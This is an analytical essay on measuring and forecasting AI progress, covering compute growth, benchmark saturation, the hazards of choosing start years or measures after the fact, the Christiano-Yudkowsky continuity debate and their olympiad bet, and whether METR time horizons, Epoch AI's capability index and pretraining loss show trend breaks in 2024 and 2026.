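*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the computation used to train more than 100 notable AI systems since 1952. Training computation doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010 (about 1.5-fold growth a year), in line with the improvement in computer chips. After that it doubled about every six months (about fourfold a year). Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies computation by about 60 and the faster one by about a million. Epoch AI has since put the growth for leading models at four to five times a year.

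Before 2010, the computing power used to train AI systems grew at a rate typical of other uses of computers. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power behind chess programs grew by 38% a year, doubling every 26 months. The computing power that the US weather service uses for forecasts grew by 48% a year, doubling every 21 months. Computing power for AI training grew faster once developers began to spend much more on each system.

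As computing power grew exponentially, weather forecasts improved linearly. The average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing power came with an improvement of a third of a degree. At 48% growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about six years, so the error should have fallen by nearly 0.06 degrees a year, and it did.

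By the same arithmetic, AI results should have improved faster after 2010 even without better methods. A tenfold increase in training computation took 5.5 years at the old rate and takes 1.7 years at the new one, so a score that gains a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase would rise more than three times as fast. A trend that spans 2010 therefore combines two periods in which training computation grew at very different rates.

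Fewer than a fifth of the systems that Sevilla and colleagues studied date from before 2010, and those are spread over almost sixty years. The change in slope is large enough that considerable error in the individual estimates would not eliminate it, but the exact year it occurred is much less certain.

### Why few tests last

Chess and weather forecasting have long performance records partly because neither runs out of test material. A stronger chess opponent is always possible, and there is new weather to forecast every day. Most benchmarks are useful only while programs still get some of the questions wrong.

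The surviving records probably make past progress look slower than it was, because only problems that stayed difficult left long records. Researchers worked on recognizing speech in phone calls for more than twenty years, but a test that programs solved in two years would have left only a short record. There is also a bias in the other direction. Grace notes that skills which are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when researchers use the measure to guide their work. For example, a program's accuracy on one set of recordings is easier to track than the range of rooms, accents and microphones it can handle.

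Programs have reached human performance much sooner on newer benchmarks. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) plots several well-known tests on one graph, with the first result on each test set at −1 and human performance at 0. Programs took many years to reach the human level on older tests such as Switchboard and MNIST, but only about one year on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018. The graph shows how quickly programs closed the gap between the first result and human performance, but a small initial gap also makes progress look fast. If the first program scores 80% and people score 85%, a gain of five points covers the full distance from −1 to 0.

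*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and image processing. A large share quickly approached saturation, and many others never came into wide use and left no usable record. On benchmarks with enough results to follow, progress often came in unpredictable bursts.

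The pattern has continued since. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it in early 2026, a shorter period than the gap between two rounds of the protein contest.

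## Choosing the starting year and the measure after seeing the data

When benchmarks last only a year or two, graphs of AI progress cover short periods, and a short piece of almost any smooth curve looks straight. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 7% a year. Its curve is 1.23 times as steep after three years as at the start, and 7.6 times as steep after thirty. A straight line between the first and last values over three years stays within about half a point of the curve, so a measurement error of one point would hide the difference. Halfway through the thirty years, a straight line drawn the same way is at 431, while the curve is at 276.

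Gaps between results can instead make steady progress look sudden. In the protein contest, the best score on the hardest proteins rose by 28 points between the 2018 and 2020 rounds. DeepMind may have gained 14 points in each year or nearly all 28 in a few months. Either way, the graph has no result for 2019 and shows a jump in 2020.

### How far ahead a short record reaches

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows how forecast errors depend on the length of the record. In its basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so the cost continues from its new level after each one instead of returning to its earlier trend.

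A forecaster with *m* years of data averages the yearly changes and extends that rate *τ* years into the future. New shocks will add up along the way, which contributes *τ* to the expected squared error, counting the variance of one year's shock as one unit. The estimated rate is also slightly wrong. Its squared error is 1/*m*, and extending the rate over *τ* years multiplies that by *τ*². The total is

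expected squared error = τ + τ²/m

| Years of data | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 17.5 | 220 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 60 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 6.25 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 5 | 20 |

The length of the record hardly matters for a forecast one year ahead. For a forecast twenty years ahead, the error is 100 units with five years of data, and 80 of those units come from not knowing the rate. With twenty years of data, the total error falls to 40. More data can't reduce it below 20, because future shocks can't be predicted from past data.

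Farmer and Lafond estimated that solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year, with a typical yearly shock of about 15%. If the shocks are independent, roughly one in 15 five-year windows would show prices rising even though the underlying rate never changed. A twenty-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 4.5 if it were based on five years of data, and 2.6 if it were based on twenty.

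To test the model, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. Starting from each past year, they used only the five most recent yearly changes to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks in neighbouring years that tend to go in the same direction, and a version of the formula that allows for this matched the errors well. When they lengthened the window of past data from four years to eight, 12 and 16, the errors fell roughly as they should if each technology improves at a constant rate.

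The test itself relies on some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their full records showed no significant improvement, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. The records also cover only costs, not the abilities of AI systems.

### When old data mislead

The formula assumes a constant underlying rate. Suppose instead that progress sped up four years ago, and a forecaster wants to look five years ahead. Any window longer than four years mixes the old rate with the new one. The table adds the resulting bias to the formula and gives the size of the speed-up as a multiple of the typical yearly shock.

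| Years of data used | No change in rate | Rate rose by half a shock a year | Rate rose by one shock a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| 16 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 20.6 |

After the larger speed-up, the forecaster should discard all earlier data. After the smaller one, eight or even 16 years of data still give a better forecast than four, although most of the longer record comes from a period when the rate was lower. The forecaster also has to work out which speed-up has happened. Four years of data are enough to estimate the new rate only to within about half a shock a year, so the smaller speed-up would be hard to distinguish from chance.

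Farmer and Lafond mention a compromise, a weighted average in which older years count for less. Their records contained several clear trend breaks, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts overall. Growth in the computation used to train AI systems did have a break large enough to ruin a forecast, around 2010, so a single trend fitted to all the data since 1952 would have been far too slow by 2015.

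### Picking the start afterwards

The average yearly change over a period is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. The values in between have no effect, so the choice of first year determines one of the only two values that matter. A starting score that happens to be ten points below the trend adds two points a year to a five-year average but only half a point a year to a twenty-year one. Fitting a line through all the results makes the first one less important, but results at the ends still affect the slope most.

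The Swedish chess ratings from the previous section show how much one year can matter. The table divides the record into two periods, from 1984 to a split year and from that year to 2020.

| Year of the split | Elo points a year before | Elo points a year after |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 57 | 49 |
| 2008 | 67 | 28 |

Chess programs' progress appears to slow slightly if the data is split in 2007 but by more than half if it is split in 2008, only because the later split moves the 303-point jump of 2008 into the earlier period. Someone who wanted to argue that chess programs had stagnated could choose 2008 and give a respectable reason, such as the change of test computers that year.

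A famous release is a tempting but unrepresentative starting point for a graph. A model often becomes famous because it was far better than its predecessors, so progress may slow afterward while other developers catch up. Epoch AI's index, for example, is almost flat for the first year after GPT-4, so starting a graph there makes later gains look like a sudden acceleration.

Researchers sometimes don't choose the window deliberately, as when they judge progress over their own careers. METR avoids the choice by publishing doubling times from several starting years. The greatest risk comes from trying many dates and reporting the most striking one. Suppose a statistical test has a 5% chance of finding a false trend break when the analyst fixes the date beforehand. If the analyst tries ten dates and the tests are independent, the chance of finding at least one false break is about 40%. Neighbouring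 dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

Holding back the latest results guards against this. An analyst could use results up to the end of 2024 to choose the starting year, the curve and any break date, write down a forecast, and then compare it with the results from 2025 and 2026. If the apparent break was a run of luck, the faster pace will probably not continue. Farmer and Lafond also held back later results when testing their thousands of forecasts.

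Holding back later results to test a forecast fails if the analyst already knows roughly what those results were, which is hard to avoid with well-known AI models. The test also works only once. An analyst who adjusts the starting year until the forecast fits has used the held-back data to choose the trend, and needs new data to test it.

### Smooth measures and hindsight

People can also choose the measure on the vertical axis after seeing the results. This was a central issue in a long written debate in September 2021 between Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano expected progress to be continuous on measures people care about. Yudkowsky objected that people find such measures once they know the outcome.

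Christiano's case is mainly economic. If something is valuable, many people compete to improve it and soon find the easy gains, so later progress consists of many small improvements. Before anyone builds an AI that can do something extraordinary, someone will have built a slightly worse one, because that would already be worth a lot of money. Christiano accepted that jumps happen, but mostly in fields where few people have been working, such as computer Go before DeepMind arrived. He saw slow, laborious progress in translation, image recognition and self-driving cars.

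He also said that a research project counts as a surprise if it produces something worth far more than the project cost. Even celebrated inventions could look modest on the right measure. Christiano thought that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, had cut the computation needed by only a factor of about three compared with a well-tuned version of the older design. Yudkowsky doubted that figure.

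Yudkowsky agreed that something always changes smoothly, but denied that the important consequences must therefore be smooth. In a nuclear reactor, the *multiplication factor* is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out at 0.999 and grows at 1.001. As builders assembled the first reactor, the multiplication factor would have risen gradually on a graph, but the reactor's behaviour changed completely when the factor passed 1. Someone looking back could truthfully say that an almost-working reactor had existed an hour earlier, but that reactor would have given little warning of the change.

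Yudkowsky thought the same could happen with AI if a small improvement in design let a system handle a much wider range of tasks or improve itself. Having 95% of the necessary technology may produce less than 10% of the effect. He knew of no earlier digital currency, for example, that had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also considered the smooth growth of the world economy weak evidence about AI, because it combines so many activities that a jump in one barely shows.

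Their argument about Go depended on the unit used to measure progress. Christiano pointed out that programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, so it was close to the trend. A 2017 version was about eight stones stronger than the one that beat Fan Hui, and Christiano at first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of the trend.

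Yudkowsky thought Elo ratings were the obvious measure and suspected that someone had searched in hindsight for a unit that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph in stones was older than AlphaGo, but he also redid the calculation in Elo. The 2017 version of AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so AlphaGo was 11 years early. Hardware explained at least two of those years, and games between versions of the same program probably exaggerated the gap, but Christiano's overall estimate of the jump still nearly doubled, to about ten years.

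In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that $10 million supercomputers would have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and that $1,000 home computers would follow by 2030. Yudkowsky had taken this as a forecast of human-level AI around 2010, which would make it wrong. Christiano read it as a forecast for about 2030, which still looked reasonable in 2021. They agreed that Moravec had predicted the growth of computing power well, but disagreed about which price mattered.

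### The bets

Christiano answered the charge of hindsight by offering to bet on almost anything, including the economic value of language models in two, five or ten years, benchmark scores, wages and the price of computation. He argued that if Yudkowsky's way of thinking was better, Yudkowsky should win some of these bets.

Yudkowsky replied that over a few years he would extend the same trend lines as Christiano. His view implied that some trends would break upwards, but not which ones. In 2015 he could not have said that Go would be next, so he would have needed to bet on a portfolio of trends. Christiano was willing to bet on how many trends would break, but they never agreed on terms.

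Their other predictions were difficult to use to settle the disagreement. Christiano expected the world economy to double within four years before it doubled within one year. Yudkowsky expected AI to destroy humanity before such a four-year doubling, so he could never collect on a bet about it. Yudkowsky also predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from first managing a narrow task to outperforming the best people, as it had taken less time in Go than in chess. Christiano also expected these periods to last years rather than decades, so the prediction did little to show which of them was right.

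Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one clear disagreement, and Christiano set out the terms of a bet on it in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. If it happened, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit for having given it twice the probability. If it didn't, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit.

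Google and OpenAI both reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result. He had written beforehand that gold would raise his probability of a *hard takeoff*, a very rapid rise to overwhelming AI ability, from 30% to about 50%. But he had also written that it would provide little evidence about extending trends, because there was almost no trend to extend, or about crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated proofs. These reasons are credible because he gave them before he lost the bet, but they also mean that the only bet the two settled barely tested their main disagreement.

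Both positions are hard to refute. After a jump, Christiano can say that few people had been working on the problem or that the result was not worth much. When Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2, Christiano said he had no idea what it was good for and guessed that its value was small. Yudkowsky's position allows long smooth periods before a sudden change, so a smooth graph is weak evidence against it. AlphaFold 2 was a large jump on every ordinary scale of accuracy, but it can't settle the dispute unless the two agree on how to measure its value and the effort behind it.

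### Competition for the record

Scores can rise smoothly even on a measure chosen in advance if teams stop tuning a method once it beats the record. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* suggests this happened with batch normalisation.

Suppose a new method could reduce an error rate from 5% to 3%. Its inventors publish as soon as they reach 4.8%, and other teams use the method to reach 4.2%, 3.6% and 3% over the next two years. The graph shows four modest steps, although one idea made all of them possible. The steps are real, since nobody had a system with a 3% error rate in the first year, but the graph doesn't show that a project with a different incentive, such as a company working in secret, could have gone straight to 3%.

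Residual networks, another design for image recognition, seem to have beaten the ImageNet record by a wide margin, so researchers don't always stop early. One reader of the argument argued that the people building the most advanced AI will also compete for small gains, so the same incentives should keep progress smooth there too. Others replied that competition produces small gains between jumps but doesn't prevent the next jump.

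Progress can also be smooth because it consists of many small improvements. At one stage of the NanoGPT speedrun, 21 innovations had made training 15 times faster, each cutting training time by about 12% on average. A secret project that found just one of them would not have gained a large lead. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to fully tune each new method when it first appears and measure how much it can achieve.

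### Tests for a measure

A forecast is easiest to judge if its author names the measure, the starting year and the rule for extending the trend before the results are known. Christiano tried to do this in his second prediction about the olympiad, which gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but he committed to a rule that usually selected problem 6.

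Readers pointed out that the rule could select a problem that is hard for people but routine for software, such as certain inequalities. A measure can therefore be fixed in advance and still be a poor substitute for what people care about. Measures that are closer to what people care about often take longer to show results. World output reflects many of the things people want from AI, but Yudkowsky thought it would give no warning.

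The measure also has to mean the same thing throughout the window. Farmer and Lafond consider electricity a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is comparable from one decade to another, although the cost of making power cleaner and safer complicates the record. Television sets are a worse case because they improved so much that the falling price per set understates the progress. Benchmark scores also stop being comparable whenever the questions or scoring rules change.

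Predicting new data is the hardest test to pass by choosing the measure or starting year after the fact. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used this test to compare cumulative production with calendar time as the horizontal axis. In forecasts based on five yearly changes, production was only slightly more accurate, even though it has the more plausible explanation. Many engineers expect costs to follow cumulative production because manufacturers learn by making things. When one method was too optimistic, the other usually was too.

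The portfolio that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed could meet all these conditions. Suppose they had chosen twenty benchmarks, extended each trend by three years and forecast a range that the result had a 5% chance of exceeding. If the ranges were right, about one benchmark would exceed its range by chance. Five or more would do so only about once in 400 times, provided the benchmarks were independent. In practice, a single new method could raise scores on many of them at once, so the portfolio would need to cover very different abilities. For the same reason, five benchmarks exceeding their ranges in the same year would be weaker evidence than five doing so over a decade.

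## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

In 2024, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index both began to rise faster, within months of each other. Some researchers think AI progress itself sped up, while others suspect that the tests changed or that time horizons will soon level off. The choice of unit, starting year and curve-fitting method affects which view the data seem to support.

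### Doubling times since 2019

People usually summarise METR's data as showing that AI time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 and about every 3.5 months from 2024. The earlier rate multiplies time horizons by about 3.3 each year, and the later rate by roughly ten. After two years at the faster rate, they would have doubled about seven times instead of three and a half, which would put them two years ahead of the old trend.

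METR's own estimates vary more than this summary suggests:

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, January 2026 tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

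When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed almost the same, but its estimate for the period since 2023 fell by a fifth, to 131 days. That is barely inside the range of 129 to 211 days that METR had given for the old tasks.

The trend before 2024 depends on very few models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025. Only five came out before 2024, with none between May 2020 and March 2022. When METR first suggested in March 2025 that the pace might have increased, it had only six models from 2024 onwards. By April 2026 its results covered 26 models in all, according to Poleg's *The Task Horizon*.

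Comparing a few pairs of models gives a rough idea of when the pace changed. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2.

| Period | Time horizon | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2023–2025) | 3.5 to 60 minutes | 4.1 | 5.7 |
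| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 (2025–2026) | 1 to 12 hours | 3.6 | 3.2 |

On these figures, the pace increased twice, and the larger increase came after 2024. The last row is the least certain because METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end implies a doubling every 4.7 months and the high end a doubling every 1.9 months, so even the slower rate is faster than the one in the row above. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the January task set as nearly saturated, which makes the newest models the hardest to measure, and those models also affect the recent slope the most.

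The result in the second row may come partly from tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found hardly get more difficult for AI as they get longer. This doesn't explain the third row, which starts at an hour. Errors in the human working times are also an unlikely explanation, since ErnestScribbler found that they barely affect the doubling time unless they grow with task length.

### Epoch AI's forecasting test

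A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one. A participant in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raised this objection when someone proposed comparing the two on METR's data. In April 2026, Epoch AI avoided this problem by comparing how well different curves predicted results that had not been used to fit them.

It used four measures: its capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure it compared eight curves:

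- a single straight line
- one line for reasoning models and another for the rest
- a line with at most one break, placed wherever it fitted best
- three curves that bend upwards by different amounts
- an exponential
- a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, used it to predict the later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. For the capability index, the first forecasts used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. It also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve did best.

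On three of the four measures, a single straight line fit the data worse than curves that sped up. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best overall, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

The test protects against fitting noise but not entirely against hindsight. Epoch AI gave reasoning models a separate line after seeing that they were better. Nobody could have done this in June 2024, because the first reasoning model came out that September. But the finding of a speed-up doesn't depend on that choice, since several smoothly bending curves also beat the straight line on individual measures.

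A larger limitation is that there is little data from before the change. The index data start in March 2022 with GPT-3.5, and Epoch AI describes the speed-up relative to a straight line from 2023 onwards. The slower period therefore includes the year after GPT-4, when the best score hardly moved. These data can't rule out that progress from 2020 to 2022 was as fast as it has been since 2024, in which case 2023 was a lull and the later pace is a return to normal.

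The index covers about two and a half years before September 2024 and 1.6 years between then and the test. For records that short, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough uncertainty of about one typical yearly shock in the difference between the two rates. The rise from 6 to 14 points a year is more than twice that uncertainty only if a typical shock is below four points. Shocks of a few points are plausible, given how unevenly the index rose after GPT-4.

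The date of the break is uncertain too. Epoch AI had earlier placed the break in its index in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. One suggestion in the discussion of METR's trend is that reinforcement learning began to improve models before they wrote out long chains of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at programming, which led people to suspect that it had been trained with reinforcement learning.

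Epoch AI also warns that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and AI companies have worked hard on them. Other abilities may not have improved as quickly. WeirdML is a programming test too, but it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its data could easily fail to show a break in the trend.

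### Whether newer tests bent the scale

Lewis offers another explanation for WeirdML's straight line. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, around the same time as reasoning models, and most tested mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning. They also tend to have steeper slopes than older benchmarks, so they separate models more sharply. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so its trend doesn't include a switch from an older test to a sharper new one.

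Suppose ability rises by one unit every year, and scores on a new test rise twice as fast with ability as scores on the old one. If a researcher assumes that both tests' scores rise at the same rate, the calculated progress will be one unit a year on the old test and two on the new one. Joining two different tests can create a sudden break that smoothly rescaling a measure can't.

Epoch AI's calculation estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for differences in steepness. But it also includes a penalty that holds the slopes down. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times as steep as older ones with the penalty, and about twice as steep without it. If the true ratio is two and the index uses 1.5, recent progress looks a third faster than it was. Correcting for this would reduce 14 points a year to about 10.5, still well above six points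 a year.

This rough calculation leaves out Lewis's other concern, that the new benchmarks changed what the index measures. If designers add many reasoning tests just as reasoning models arrive, the index gives more weight to the new models' particular strength. Estimating the slopes more accurately wouldn't correct that.

METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Longer projects usually involve many steps, so they distinguish better between models. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 90%, its odds of getting one step right rise from 4 to 9, or 2.25-fold. Its odds of completing a ten-step task rise from 0.12 to 0.54, or about 4.5-fold. METR fits a single slope for each model across both kinds of task. Lewis found that progress sped up at about the point when models had mastered the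 short tasks and could improve further only on the long ones.

If Lewis is right, the time horizon and the capability index may agree because they share a flaw. He calls the evidence far from conclusive. The mathematics index loosely fits his account. Only one of its main benchmarks predates 2024, that benchmark has a shallower slope, and the index seems to bend less than Epoch AI's main index.

Two checks could help distinguish a real break from a flaw in the scale. Researchers could remove METR's short tasks and recalculate the trend using only the long ones. If the bend came from joining the short and long tasks, it should disappear. They could also run old and new models on one fixed set of tests whose slopes are similar from the easiest to the hardest, where a real speed-up should still appear.

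Comparing companies provides another check. If the scale exaggerates gains above a certain score, every company's models should appear to speed up as they pass that score. If the cause was a change in training methods, each company should speed up when it adopts the new methods. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments, argues that the 2024 break in Epoch AI's index was specific to OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025.

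Anthropic's scores on the index roughly support this:

| Models | Period | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 – June 2024 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 – February 2025 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | February – November 2025 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | November 2025 – June 2026 | 12 | 21 |

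The apparent speed-up in 2024 in the second row disappears when the third row is included. Between 130 and 150 points, Anthropic's models gained about 14 points a year, only slightly more than before. This is evidence that the scale doesn't simply stretch above 130, unless Anthropic's real progress happened to slow at the same time. It is weaker evidence against Lewis's other concern, because tests that favour reasoning would help each company only once it had strong reasoning models.

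METR also examined Anthropic's later speed-up and found that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI's help with research had probably caused much of the speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause, that Anthropic got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. On that account, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the industry's record did not speed up a second time.

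### An S-curve fitted to the same data

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models, and its midpoint, where growth in minutes is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. They did this to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make their own forecast.

They got such a different result from METR partly because they measured errors differently. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so what counts is how many doublings a model lies from the line. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, in minutes. Two invented models show how much this matters:

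| | Real horizon | Curve's value | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.001 | 1 |
| Recent model | 120 minutes | 130 minutes | 100 | 0.013 |

The recent model's error counts about 90,000 times as much as the early one's when measured in minutes, but the early model's error counts 75 times as much as the recent one's when measured in doublings. The fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on models from the last year or two. Their time horizons rose by a fairly steady number of minutes, so the nearly straight middle of an S-curve fits them well. The fit in doublings has to match the trend across all the years since 2019, which favours an exponential.

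On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve starts as a straight line and then bends downwards. It never gets steeper, so a single S-curve can't reproduce an increase in the doubling rate in 2024. When the curve is fitted in minutes, this failure adds little to the measured error. GPT-4's time horizon was three and a half minutes, so a curve could put it and every earlier model ten times too low and still miss each by at most about three minutes.

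Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty grows with the time horizon. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 could be wrong by many hours, while its estimate for GPT-2 can only be wrong by seconds. Ordinary least squares assumes that an error of a given size is equally likely for every model, which is much closer to true when errors are measured in doublings rather than minutes.

The S-curve's typical error was about five minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, since METR never tried to minimise error in minutes, and their S-curve also has an extra adjustable number. Their more flexible exponential model confirms the problem. It could have matched METR's curve almost exactly, but its typical error was 54 minutes because they had fitted it to success on individual tasks.

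The S-curve can still be tested against later models. Its formula multiplies a ceiling by a fraction that rises from 0 to 1 and equals a half at the midpoint, so the ceiling is twice the midpoint value. The model in the data closest to the midpoint is o3, which was released seven weeks before it and has a time horizon of about two hours. That implies a ceiling of about four hours. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint and had a time horizon of only a little over two hours on METR's original tasks, so the ceiling can't be much higher than four hours.

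Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives METR's first estimate for it as 4 hours 50 minutes, which is above the ceiling. One noisy estimate would not be enough to reject the curve, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the low end of its range, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. Faisal reported that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a working week, about ten times the ceiling. The new tasks differ from the old ones, but not enough to explain a tenfold gap.

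Ge and colleagues' second model has fared better so far. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. As the first curve levels off, the second keeps the product rising, so separate advances can look like one long exponential. Ge and colleagues placed the midpoint of the basic-ability curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026.

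Under this model, if basic ability has levelled off and reasoning is halfway to its ceiling, the total can at most double again. Researchers can test this, because time horizons would pass that limit around the end of September 2026 if they kept doubling every 3.6 months. METR's November update shows no slowdown, but few of its models can have come out since June. The more general warning that growth may stop if new advances stop applies to any exponential trend and remains untested.

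### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure on which the trend appears to break in 2026 rather than in 2024. *Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text before it receives any reinforcement learning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. A model is given the start of a text, such as "I really like", and assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better.

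OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees better prediction as the main source of AI's abilities. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes using loss to compare AI companies and set shared safety standards. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

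METR fitted two joined straight lines to data from 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give speedups of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss.

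Loss captures little of what happened in 2024, because the kind of training that changed most was reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on it. The table compares OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

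| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on the capability index differ by up to 22 points. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. The two measures rank these models differently, so no change of scale could convert one measure into the other.

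This comparison is evidence of a real change in 2024. The three models were nearly identical in their basic ability to predict code, so something in the later training of o1 and o3 made them much better at the tests. The comparison doesn't establish how large the change was, because its size in points depends on how many of the tests reward reasoning.

### The break of 2026

The factor of seven depends heavily on the years before the break. GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022 in both METR's and Epoch AI's data, and GPT-4 came out a year later.

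| Earlier period | Fall in loss per year | 2026 rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (2022–2023) | 0.08 | 2 times as fast |
| GPT-4 to o3 (2023–2025) | 0.004 | about 40 times as fast |
| METR's fitted line (2022 to early 2026) | 0.022 | 7 times as fast |

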